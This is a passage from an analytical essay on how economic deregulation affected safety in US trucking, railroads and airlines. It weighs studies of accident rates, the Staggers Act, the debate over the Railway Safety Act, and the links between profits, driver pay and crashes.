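Arguments against safety rules now use the same arithmetic. In *The Railway Safety Act would shift freight from safer rails to deadlier roads*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, assumes that a proposed rail safety law would push freight onto trucks, causing 2.16 more deaths for every billion ton-miles that switch. It estimates about 20 extra deaths a year if 2.5 percent of the freight it considers moves and more than 120 if 15 percent does. Trucking is riskier than rail, but the percentages are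 assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any accidents that the law would prevent on the railroads.

### The rise since 2009

The long decline ended in about 2009. In 2024, the latest year with official figures, 5,340 people died in large-truck crashes, 58 percent more than in 2009, while truck mileage was only 14 percent higher. Per truck mile, 22 percent more passenger-vehicle occupants and about 61 percent more truck occupants died in 2024 than in 2009. IIHS describes death rates as having varied little since 2009, which understates these increases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Large Trucks* (2026) lists 1.46 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles in 2015, 1.77 in 2022 and 1.58 in 2024.

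Truck crash rates are harder to compare across the whole period because the government adopted a new way of estimating truck mileage in 2007, and the total jumped by 37 percent in a single year. FMCSA warns against comparing truck rates from before and after that change. Corsi (2012) does this in *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation*, reporting that the fatal crash rate fell by 77 percent between 1975 and 2009. If trucks drove about as far in 2007 as in 2006, the true decline was closer to 69 percent, which is still very large.

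Dividing deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles avoids the problem, because the new method left that total unchanged. The 1975 counts in FMCSA's *Trends Table 1. Large Truck and Bus Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019* work out to 0.363 deaths in truck and bus crashes per 100 million miles of all traffic. According to *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2012*, the rate fell from 0.205 in 2000 to 0.137 in 2011. By 2022 it had risen to 0.192, reversing most of that decline.

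Part of the increase comes from the choice of starting year and from changes in how trucks are classified. In 2009 a deep recession had reduced freight and traffic. The death rate per truck mile in 2024 was almost the same as in 2007. The number of large trucks in fatal crashes rose by 487 from 2015 to 2016, but 329 vehicles were included in the 2016 count only because officials had reclassified them from pickups to large trucks. The classification changed again in 2020, so counts before and after that year aren't directly comparable. Even so, seventeen years without progress is a poor record, especially compared with other traffic. Between 2009 and 2024, crash deaths rose by 80 percent among truck drivers and by 3 percent among passenger-vehicle drivers. In 2024, the death rate for all traffic fell by 5.6 percent, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026),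 while deaths per truck mile fell by about 2 percent.

None of these agencies attributes the rise to deregulation. Corsi sees no direct link between deregulation and the risk from trucks, but this is a premise of his analysis, and his figures end in 2009, the low point. FMCSA cautions that the crash databases contain no information on cause or fault. The agency plans to study what contributes to fatal truck crashes, according to *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, an article in the trucking trade magazine Overdrive.

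The 1980 Act is an unlikely cause because deaths per mile fell for more than 25 years before they began to rise. The type of truck involved is also evidence against the Act being the cause. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of heavy trucks in fatal crashes rose only from 3,519 to 3,578. The number of medium trucks (10,001 to 26,000 pounds) rose from 1,297 to 1,618, about four-fifths of the total increase. Many of these are delivery trucks and large pickups that work locally, whereas the Act mainly deregulated companies hauling freight between states.

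## Why did railroads become safer after 1980?

Railroads became safer after 1980 mainly because they could finally afford to repair their track. The studies of airlines and trucks show at most that economic deregulation did little harm to safety. The railroad record supports the stronger claim that lifting price controls prevented accidents. The rate of collisions and derailments peaked in 1978 and had fallen by three-quarters by the early 2000s, according to Savage. But federal inspectors also checked the track more often in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from deregulation.

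### From price controls to broken rails

A railroad pays for its own track, while trucks and barges use highways and waterways that governments build. A railroad short of money can therefore save by putting off repairs, and by the 1970s many were short of money. In 1975 the industry earned only 1.2 percent on its investment, according to GAO's *Railroad Regulation* (1990), and 11 of the 36 largest railroads lost money in 1976.

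The ICC's controls on prices and line closures drained the railroads' cash. Until 1978 the ICC barred railroads from negotiating contracts with individual customers. A request to close a line could take several years, during which the railroad kept running trains at a loss. In 1975 regulation covered all railroad activity but only about 44 percent of trucking and 15.5 percent of inland shipping, the railroads' competitors.

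GAO blames the railroads' trouble not only on regulation but also on the new interstate highways, the movement of industry to the South and West, growing imports and low labour productivity. Deregulation could not undo any of these, though it gave the railroads more room to adapt.

By June 1976 the largest railroads had put off more than $4 billion of maintenance and investment. They were also running new, heavier freight cars over the neglected track, and rails broke. Savage found that the number of accidents caused by track defects per mile of track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. Derailments had also become more dangerous to bystanders because trains carried more flammable liquids and pressurised gases. In 1969 tank cars burst in a series of accidents, with disastrous results for people living beside the tracks.

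Railroad safety worsened as the railroads ran out of money and improved as their finances recovered. This makes the case for deregulation stronger for railroads than for airlines, whose safety was already improving before 1978.

### What the money changed

After the Staggers Act loosened these controls, the largest railroads earned an average of 4.9 percent on their investment in the 1980s, up from 2.5 percent in the 1970s. Their capital spending per mile of track, adjusted for inflation, rose considerably starting in 1982. Savage calls this spending the "proximate cause" of the fall in track-caused accidents during the 1980s.

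The rate of track-caused accidents fell 75 percent between 1978 and the early 2000s, but some of that fall was a recovery from an unusually bad year. The rate had risen by about two-thirds from 1975 to 1978, so the decline from 1975 was about 58 percent.

Trespasser deaths and deaths at road crossings offer a rough comparison, because better track does little to prevent either. Trespasser deaths per capita levelled off in 1975. Crossing deaths per motor vehicle had been falling quickly since 1967, and in the 1970s the federal government began paying 90 percent of the cost of lights and gates at public crossings. Neither trend changed noticeably with deregulation, but the trend in track-caused accidents did, as we would expect if the money spent on track made the difference.

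Crossings and trespassing account for most railroad deaths. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage, 1998) reports that they made up 92 percent of the 1,039 deaths in 1996, while collisions and derailments killed nine passengers and eleven employees. Deregulation probably prevented many wrecks, but far fewer deaths than the accident figures might suggest.

Accidents began to fall after 1978, two years before the Staggers Act and four years before track spending took off, so the timing doesn't fit this account neatly. Earlier steps towards deregulation may explain part of this decline, since a 1976 law had made it easier to close lines and the ICC began to accept contracts in 1978. The government was also putting billions of dollars into Conrail, and federal inspectors had started to examine much more track.

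### Less sorting in the yards

Railroads also became safer by changing how they moved freight. A traditional freight train carries cars for many customers, and workers must sort the cars in yards, a process called switching. A unit train carries a single commodity, such as coal, from one origin to one destination without sorting. As unit trains spread, yard and switching miles fell from 30 percent of all train miles in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent by 2003. This decline improved safety because 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings.

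These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that 65 percent of accidents in the 1970s happened in yards, on 30 percent of the miles. The yard rate was then 0.65 ÷ 0.30, or 2.17 times the average, and the rate elsewhere was 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or half the average. If yards accounted for only 11 percent of miles and nothing else changed, the overall rate, as a share of its old level, would be:

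(0.11 × 2.17) + (0.89 × 0.50) = 0.68

That is a fall of about a third. If the 65 percent figure is for the early 2000s instead, the same method gives a fall of about half. The actual fall was three-quarters, so the railroads must also have become safer in other ways, as Savage concluded.

Economic deregulation was partly responsible for the spread of unit trains. The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a summary of a study by two of its researchers, says they were largely impractical before 1980. Savage dates their spread to the late 1970s, around when the ICC began to accept contracts. Either way, the railroads adopted them to save money, and the drop in accidents was a by-product, like the safer routes that trucks could take after 1980.

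### The estimate that Staggers explains 89 percent

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation, published the best-known estimate of how the Staggers Act affected safety. In 2016 its researchers Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin tried to separate the effects of economic deregulation from those of safety regulation, which had been expanding at the same time. They used data from 1975 to 2013 on freight railroads with annual revenue above $250 million. Accidents on these railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, while their freight traffic, measured in ton-miles, roughly doubled.

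Ellig and McLaughlin measured regulation with RegData, a database built from the text of the federal rulebook. Software counts words that require or forbid something, such as "must", "shall" and "prohibited", and estimates how far each passage applies to a particular industry. By this count, the Federal Railroad Administration's safety rules have quadrupled since 1975.

They then ran regressions on the accident rates of individual railroads. In simplified form:

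accident rate = a level for each railroad + a × S + b × (S ÷ t) + c × safety restrictions + other factors

S is 0 before the Staggers Act and 1 afterwards, and t is the number of years since the Act. Dividing S by t lets the estimated effect build up, quickly at first and then more slowly, instead of arriving all at once in 1980. The main estimates were about −18.73 for a and +11.39 for b, so the estimated effect of the Act is −18.73 + 11.39 ÷ t accidents per million miles.

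| Years since the Act | Estimated change in accidents per million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | −7.3 |
| 5 | −16.5 |
| 10 | −17.6 |
| 33 (2013) | −18.4 |

Ellig and McLaughlin concluded that the Act accounted for about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013. They found that safety rules helped mostly before 1980, when price controls weakened railroads' incentive to avoid accidents. They suggested that later rules did little because many of them prescribed a design instead of a result, which can shift a railroad's attention from preventing accidents to complying with the rules.

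The 89 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds. The Staggers variable has the same value for every railroad in a given year, and Congress left no group of similar railroads under the old controls for comparison. Anything else that changed quickly in the early 1980s and then more slowly would follow much the same curve, and its effect would be counted as the Act's in the regression. The data cover many railroads over 39 years, but the Act happened only once, and only about five years of data come before it.

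The curve also puts 40 percent of the Act's eventual effect in the first year, before track spending began to rise in 1982, which raises doubt about how much of the early improvement came from the Act. New prices and operating methods could have improved safety that soon, but so could the extra inspections that had already begun.

Ellig and McLaughlin's findings on regulation held when they tried other assumptions about how the effect built up. Their results were also similar when they left out Conrail, so federal aid to that company is unlikely to have driven them. But these checks can't separate the Act's effect from that of other industry-wide changes at the same time.

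The word count is also a crude measure of safety regulation. It gives a minor requirement the same weight as a speed limit on worn track, and it does not measure enforcement. If inspectors visited twice as often while the rules stayed the same, the count would not change, and the resulting safety gain could appear in the regression as an effect of deregulation.

### Money or inspectors?

Enforcement grew after 1978. The number of miles that government inspectors examined, relative to the length of the network, began to rise sharply at about the time the accident rate began to fall. Savage found that inspections and track spending rose and fell together so closely from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s that it is difficult to estimate how much each contributed to safety.

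The railroads attributed the increased spending to their better finances after deregulation. At a House of Representatives hearing in 1995, the safety regulators gave a different explanation, saying the railroads now "simply had the money" to respond to the agency's promptings. By their account, deregulation made the repairs affordable, but inspectors still had to push for them.

The two explanations are compatible, and evidence from the 1970s suggests that money was essential. The government had detailed track standards, with penalties, for several years before 1978, yet accidents caused by track kept rising. A fine does not help much if a railroad cannot pay for the repair. But inspections were less frequent then, so this evidence does not show what intensive enforcement could have achieved while the industry was poor.

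Comparing railroads with each other could offer a better test. The financial gains of the 1980s went mainly to the five largest companies, which earned an average of 5.7 percent on their investment, compared with 3.5 percent for the other eleven. If money was the main reason safety improved, track-caused accidents should have fallen more on the richer railroads than on poorer ones that inspectors visited equally often. A variable that has the same value for every railroad cannot show that difference.

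Evidence from other countries does not settle the question. Andrew Evans of Imperial College London reviewed railway reforms in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and Europe for the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010). He found few studies, and no evidence in them that reform had made railways less safe. That is a weaker conclusion than Ellig and McLaughlin's, and much of it concerns a different kind of reform. Most of the countries besides the United States privatised state railways or separated train operators from track owners. Governments had also generally put substantially more resources into safety regulation because they feared that reform would cause accidents, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate there too.

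### East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

Since 2023, Congress has been arguing over whether railroads need stricter safety rules. On February 3 of that year, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern train in East Palestine, Ohio. The failure derailed 38 cars, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days later, emergency officials acting on advice from the railroad and its contractors set fire to five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, because they feared an explosion. The NTSB later found that the burning was unnecessary, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

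The Railway Safety Act would expand safety regulation. It would require two-person crews on the largest railroads' freight trains and set federal standards for the trackside detectors that measure the temperature of passing wheel bearings. It would also tighten inspections, extend the rules for trains carrying hazardous materials and raise penalties.

*The Wrong Track* (Stout, 2026), a paper against the bill, reports that the train accident rate fell 38 percent, from 4.139 per million train miles in 2005 to 2.554 in 2025. Kristian Stout works at the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies with interests on either side of the issues it studies. Supporters of the bill cite a 32 percent increase in accident rates between 2013 and 2023, a figure from the Senate Commerce Committee's *During Week of East Palestine Derailment Anniversary, Cantwell Urges Commerce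 Chair*. These figures can both be correct if the rate fell steeply after 2005 and then rose for a decade. Ellig and McLaughlin's data end in 2013, so they don't cover the increase that supporters cite.

McLaughlin uses the 2016 study against the bill in *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin* (2026). He argues that safety comes mostly from investment, so making a railroad pay for extra crew leaves it less money for detectors and track. He estimates that 5 percent more regulatory restrictions would raise rail costs per unit by 2.3 percent and cut the freight carried by 4.1 percent in the first year. He is more sympathetic to rules on detectors and hazardous materials, because they address known causes of harm.

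His objection to the crew rule is reasonable, since the Federal Railroad Administration admitted in 2016 that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. But that also means there is no good evidence that smaller crews are safe. The 2016 study does not help much with this choice, because it estimated the combined effect of all safety restrictions, not the effect of any particular rule.

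Stout argues that railroads already have good reasons to prevent accidents. Within months of the derailment, the largest ones installed about 1,000 more detectors and lowered the temperature at which the detectors raise an alarm. But the railroads announced these measures in March 2023, the same month senators introduced the first version of the bill. They probably acted both to protect their property and reputation and to persuade Congress that it did not need to legislate. As in the 1980s, it is hard to separate private incentives from government pressure.

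Stout also cites a Minnesota study in which detectors every 10, 15 or 20 miles would cost more than they saved, but it covered nearly 1,000 miles of track belonging to smaller railroads, so it is weak evidence about the main lines of a company like Norfolk Southern. Detectors seem to have worked well on the national network, where accidents involving axles and bearings have fallen by roughly 81 percent since the early 1980s. The Federal Railroad Administration gives detectors much of the credit. Railroads installed many of them without a federal mandate, which supports Stout's case for voluntary action, but the record also suggests that regulators should require wider use of detectors where it is cost-effective.

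Money and union politics have also shaped the debate. The train drivers' union and the Teamsters back the bill, while the railroads say it would cost them billions of dollars and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump endorsed the bill in May 2026 as he sought union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. That week a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a five-year transport bill.

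The bill has not become law. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to attach it to either the full transport bill or a temporary extension of existing programs. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, leaned against adding it to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Congress then extended the existing programs only until December 11. Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had not voted on the transport bill by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January. Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, says the rail bill is "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

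## What made carriers spend more or less on safety?

Airlines and trucking companies that earned less tended to have more accidents, but among airlines the effect was small and appeared mainly at smaller carriers. Investors, insurers and passengers also penalized airlines for crashes, but the penalties were modest and passengers soon came back. These penalties gave carriers some reason to stay safe after deregulation, but they look too weak to replace safety rules.

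The railroads of the 1970s were an extreme case because many could not afford to repair their track. Most airlines and trucking companies could still pay for maintenance and training after deregulation, so the question for them is how much they chose to spend once competition had cut into their profits.

### Why profits might affect safety

In the simplest economic theory, profits have no effect on safety. Dammen (2005), in *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics*, reasons that a trucking company should spend on safety until the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected accident costs. Whether new brakes are worth buying therefore doesn't depend on how profitable the company was that year.

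Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, lists several reasons why a carrier's finances might affect its safety. A company short of cash may be unable to borrow for repairs or training, even if they would pay for themselves. Customers cannot easily see how safe a company is, so one that needs money can cut safety spending and keep charging the same price until its reputation suffers. A company close to bankruptcy may also take more risks with safety, as critics of deregulation feared.

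The gamble depends on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. For the owners, skimping on maintenance pays if:

money saved > added chance of a crash × (cost of the crash or value of the company, whichever is smaller)

Suppose that skimping on safety saves an airline $1 million a year and adds a 1 percent chance of a crash that would cost it $200 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so an airline worth $500 million should not skimp. If the airline is worth only $20 million, its owners can lose at most that much. Their expected loss is $200,000, so they come out $800,000 ahead on average, while creditors and victims bear the rest of the cost of a crash.

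Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to passengers almost completely, so a crash hurts a healthy airline mostly through higher premiums and lost customers in later years. An airline that expects to fail within months has little reason to worry about either.

Some carriers were financially weak before deregulation. Moses and Savage point out that the CAB based fare increases on the industry's average performance, so some airlines lost money even under its protection. The temptation to gamble on safety therefore existed before 1978, and the question is whether it shows up in accident records.

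### Airline profits and accidents

Rose tested this on 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, so that the cost of a crash could not itself drag down the profit figure. Her model, in simplified form, is:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience, the share of international flights and anything that affected all airlines in a given year. Her main estimate of b was −0.97, so if the margin rises by five percentage points, say from 5 to 10 percent, accidents are multiplied by exp(−0.97 × 0.05), or 0.95, a fall of about 5 percent. For fatal accidents, the estimated fall was more than 15 percent.

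The estimate for all accidents is 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. William Evans found almost the same figure for 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, though his data overlap with hers.

Airlines with good managers might have both higher profits and fewer accidents, even if profits themselves had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it. But a change within an airline, such as hiring worse managers, could still have hurt both profits and safety.

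In Rose's data, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year, so a five-point drop in an airline's margin offset less than one year of ordinary improvement. That helps explain why accident rates stayed on trend after 1978. Even if competition had cut every airline's margin by five points, the resulting rise in accidents would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Earlier researchers had found no link between profits and accidents. Devra Golbe studied 11 trunk airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70 and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Her samples were too small to settle the question. Airlines in Rose's data averaged 1.35 accidents a year, so a 5 percent reduction means one fewer accident per airline in about 15 years. At that rate, 11 airlines would have had about 60 accidents in four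 years, and chance alone would typically change that total by about eight, or 13 percent. Trunk airlines were larger and probably had more accidents than that, but it takes about 400 accidents for the chance variation to shrink to 5 percent, and Rose had nearly 1,000 in her data.

Golbe also studied the airlines where the effect was weakest. Rose divided her sample into 15 small, 14 medium and 6 large airlines. The table shows the effect her estimates imply for a five-point rise in the operating margin, comparing each airline with its own average. Incidents are hazards that did not end in an accident, such as near-collisions.

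| Average departures a year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | −13% | −19% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −9% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 | −3% (not distinguishable from zero) | +4% |

The differences between large and small airlines could be due to chance in the accident data, but not in the incident data. Incident reports are less reliable because airlines can leave events out. But if struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the true link between financial trouble and incidents would be stronger than the table shows. The rise in incidents at profitable large airlines is hard to explain, except perhaps as better reporting.

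Rose suggests that safety at large airlines held steady because they can draw on deeper reserves, because the public knows more about their safety, and because the FAA may watch them more closely. The explanation based on reserves would mean that large airlines can stay safe without regulation, while the one based on the FAA would mean that regulation kept them steady. Her data cannot separate these explanations. The data also omit commuter airlines, which had the worst safety records, because nobody had reliable financial figures for them.

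### Risk near the profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in later data, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, which Madsen estimated from its recent performance. The chance of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that results departed from the target in either direction. The period included 915 accidents, and the pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

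Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. A manager slightly short of a target might reach it by putting off some training. A manager far short would still miss it, and one far ahead doesn't need the savings.

He argues that earlier studies disagreed because they fitted a straight line to the data. If risk peaks in the middle, the line's slope depends on which airlines are in the sample. It slopes down if most are above their targets, slopes up if most are below, and is flat if they are evenly spread.

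Rose's and Madsen's results both imply fewer accidents at airlines doing better than usual. They can also agree about an airline that loses money year after year. Its target, set by its own past, would be low, so it could be weak by Rose's measure and on target by Madsen's, and both would imply more accidents. They conflict over a healthy airline that suddenly has a terrible year, because Rose's estimates imply more accidents in the following year and Madsen's imply fewer. A regression that included both the operating margin and the distance above or below the target would help decide between them.

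Evidence from trucking gives more support to Rose, at least on the danger of low profits. GAO (1991) matched the finances of more than 500 large trucking companies with their accident rates two years later. Companies that had lost 0.3 percent or more on their shareholders' equity had 1.44 accidents per million miles, 27 percent above the average of 1.13. Companies with middling profits had the lowest rates. The most profitable did somewhat worse, and those with operating margins of 6 percent or more had accident rates 12 percent above average. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Madsen expected to hold in other industries. But GAO compared companies with each other, not with their own targets, so its figures don't test that pattern directly.

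GAO's comparison did not adjust for differences such as company size, even though the smallest companies in its data had accident rates 20 percent above average. Companies with plenty of cash also had more accidents than those with little. GAO had no explanation for this result, which contradicts the idea that financial strain makes companies dangerous.

Other studies of trucking also suggest a link between profit and safety. Bruning estimated in 1987 that a 10 percent improvement in a company's return on investment cut its accident rate by 3 percent, although Moses and Savage warn that the work had statistical weaknesses. If that relationship held over a larger range, doubling the return would cut accidents by about a fifth. Among the airlines Rose studied, doubling the operating margin from 5 to 10 percent cut accidents by only a twentieth. The two measures of profit are different, but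 accident rates may well have been more sensitive to profit in trucking than in airlines. Dammen cites a 1992 finding by Beard that inspectors were less likely to order profitable companies' trucks off the road.

In *A New Look at the Longitudinal Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance*, Miller and Saldanha describe the evidence on trucking as mixed. Low profits seem to be a useful warning sign of poor safety for a group of companies, but a poor guide to any one company.

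### Did carriers cut maintenance?

If lower profits cause accidents, carriers should first have cut spending on things like maintenance. Mark Kennet looked for such cuts in the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines that belonged to seven airlines. Rose reports that the engines went longer between shop visits after deregulation but were no more likely to shut down.

On a favourable reading, airlines had been overhauling engines more often than necessary because the Civil Aeronautics Board let them pass the cost on to passengers, and competition made them stop. This fits the steep fall in accidents set off by equipment failure.

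A less comfortable reading is that airlines were using up their safety margin, as John Nance argues in his book *Blind Trust*. We would expect longer gaps between shop visits early in such a decline, before failures become more common. Kennet's data show no sign of a rise in failures, but 42 engines are too few to reveal a small rise in such a rare event. Airlines may also neglect engines last, because an engine failure disrupts their schedules.

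Accounts differ on whether trucking companies in financial trouble spent less on safety. Moses and Savage say research by Chow found that companies close to bankruptcy spent relatively less. Dammen reads the same research as showing little connection between a company's finances and its safety work, except that healthier companies replaced their trucks more often and made less use of drivers who owned their own vehicles. On either reading, Chow did not show that the weaker companies had more accidents.

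Truck drivers said in interviews that economic pressure had led them to drive less safely since 1980. But they were recalling conditions from six years earlier, and deregulation had cut their pay, which gave them reason to dislike it. Drivers had also described similar pressures in a 1970 survey, when the ICC still controlled rates.

*Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates*, a 1992 Virginia Tech study, is a better test of whether deregulation strengthened the link between companies' finances and safety. It compared preventable truck accidents in 1975–76 and 1985–86. The link grew stronger at unionised companies and at those using owner-operators, but weaker at non-union companies. This fits poorly with the theory that competition drives companies to cut corners, because non-union companies had the most freedom to do so.

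### Truck drivers' pay

Wages are a clearer case of carriers spending less. Moses and Savage report that truckers' real wages rose by half a percent a year in the 1970s and fell by 3 percent a year from 1980 to 1985, a total drop of about 14 percent. They expected the damage to be temporary because companies would dismiss the poor drivers they had hired in the rush after 1980, and competition for workers would push wages back up.

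That recovery did not come, at least in long-distance trucking. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* reports that truck driving was one of the best-paid blue-collar jobs in the mid-20th century, before deregulation and the decline of the unions. A later survey found that the median long-haul employee earned $50,000, in 2012 dollars, for 62 hours of work a week.

Pay can affect safety by changing who takes the job, how long they stay, and how many hours they drive. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, so a driver on a low rate has to cover more miles to earn a living and may go without sleep. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review requested by Congress, describes an estimate by Michael Belzer and Stanley Sedo that the best-paid drivers worked about 60 hours a week, while drivers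 who earned 18 percent less per mile worked about 70. If miles rise in step with hours, the lower-paid drivers earned only about 4 percent less a week. We would expect this if drivers aim for a certain income and stop when they reach it.

GAO also found that drivers paid the lowest rates had about twice the odds of a recent citation or warning for speeding or for breaking the limits on working hours. The pattern held for employees but not for drivers who owned their trucks.

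Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, has done much of the research on pay and crashes. His best-known evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, a very large trucking company that raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39 percent in February 1997. Belzer and his colleagues compared the 13 months before the announcement with the 13 months after the raise took effect. They estimated that the higher pay was associated with about 50 percent fewer crashes.

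J.B. Hunt also changed its hiring when it raised pay, so the raise may not explain all of the drop in crashes. The company had been hiring beginners and training them, and it now used the higher pay to attract experienced drivers. A driver's first year is the most dangerous, so crashes would have fallen even if nobody drove more carefully. The company also said it would keep only its safest existing drivers.

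Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to deal with this by following drivers who worked at the company both before and after the raise. Their crashes fell too, even after adjusting for experience. This suggests that pay itself made some difference, although the study didn't compare the company with a similar one that gave no raise. Faulkiner and Belzer (2019), in *Returns to compensation in trucking*, found that the higher wages also kept experienced drivers at the company longer, and that these drivers had lower crash costs.

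The whole industry probably could not cut crashes in half by doing what J.B. Hunt did. One company can hire experienced drivers away from its competitors, but the competitors then have to replace them. The industry would gain only if better pay kept more people in the job or made them drive more safely. The 1980s are also a reason to expect a smaller effect. Real wages fell by about 14 percent, but fatal truck accidents per mile fell too, so safer roads and other improvements outweighed any harm from lower pay.

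Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret, because a well-managed company can afford to pay more and may be safer for other reasons. *Compensation and crash incidence* reports that companies with better benefits had fewer crashes, but that higher pay per mile was linked to more crashes or fewer, depending on how much the company already paid. BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026) describes a study of more than 40,000 trucking companies by Belzer and two colleagues, which found that the link between higher pay and fewer crashes weakens when drivers have few other job options or when companies face rising costs.

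Belzer has told Congress that deregulation increased competition, competition cut pay, and low pay harms safety. The evidence for each step is reasonable, but the size of the total effect is unknown. The decline of the unions also lowered wages, and deregulation was only one cause of that decline.

### What a crash costs an airline

Carriers might protect their safety spending even in bad years if crashes cost them enough. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman tested this using fatal airline accidents from 1962 to 1985. Rose reports that after accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Since insurance covers most of the immediate costs, investors were mainly predicting higher premiums or fewer passengers.

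Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated 34 crashes caused by pilot error from 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. The decline was about half as large when the airline was not to blame. They concluded that investors punish only airlines at fault, but Rose notes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

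They also estimated that the airline paid a total of about $10 million more for insurance over the following years, equal to a third to a half of the fall in its share value. That is less than the price of many airliners, so insurers probably bear much of the cost of a major crash and spread it across all their customers, including the safe ones.

Borenstein and Zimmerman found that accidents had virtually no effect on demand from 1960 to 1977, before deregulation. In the 13 accidents they studied from 1978 to 1985, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. One possible reason is that travellers had more airlines to choose from after 1978. If so, deregulation gave airlines a stronger incentive to avoid accidents.

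But the estimate for the later period is shaky. It implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, several times the fall in share value, and airlines that lost more revenue did not have larger falls in share value. Competitors did not clearly gain passengers either, so if the estimate is right, most people who avoided the airline stayed home. Moses and Savage put the lost revenue at about $30 million for an airline the size of Continental.

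Reputation may matter even if passengers react weakly to a crash, because crashes are so rare that a single one provides little evidence of how safe an airline is. Suppose one airline in ten is twice as dangerous as the others. After a crash, the chance that the airline involved is one of the dangerous ones rises from 10 percent to only 18 percent. A passenger's estimate of the risk of flying with it should then rise by about 7 percent, so a sensible traveller might not switch airlines.

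Rose therefore thinks that small penalties have two possible explanations. Airlines might fear losing their reputation so much that they never let safety slip, in which case a crash is just bad luck and passengers are right to forgive it. Or passengers might be too poorly informed to punish anyone. Studies of what happens after crashes cannot show which explanation is right. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein (1991) found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that the losses do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

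### The DC-10

The clearest case of a heavy financial penalty involved a manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. After one of its DC-10s, flown by American Airlines, crashed in Chicago in May 1979, the company lost about 10 percent of its market value, or $100 million, in four days. Andrew Chalk cited the case as evidence that markets can force companies to invest in safety even when customers know nothing about the technology.

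But McDonnell Douglas's shares fell another 10 percent when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the fleet. Shares of airlines that flew the DC-10 followed the same pattern. American's fell by about 2 percent after the crash, too little to distinguish from chance, and by 5.3 percent after the grounding. Shares of other airlines with DC-10s fell 2.9 percent when the FAA acted, while shares of airlines without them did not fall. Even the first drop in McDonnell Douglas's shares may partly reflect investors' fear that the FAA would order expensive changes.

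It is also unclear how much of the loss lasted. Some of it disappeared when investigators began to suspect faulty maintenance by the airline rather than the aircraft's design. Chalk estimated a net fall of 14 to 22 percent by July, but when Gordon Karels tried to reproduce this, his estimates ranged from a 21 percent loss to a 1 percent gain, and none were statistically significant.

Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso compared the DC-10's share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash and found no systematic change. After a United DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, about one in three travellers who would have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 percent of normal. McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the rest of the market, despite early reports that the hydraulic system's design was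 a major factor, but this time there was no fleet-wide grounding for investors to react to.

### Could market pressure replace the rules?

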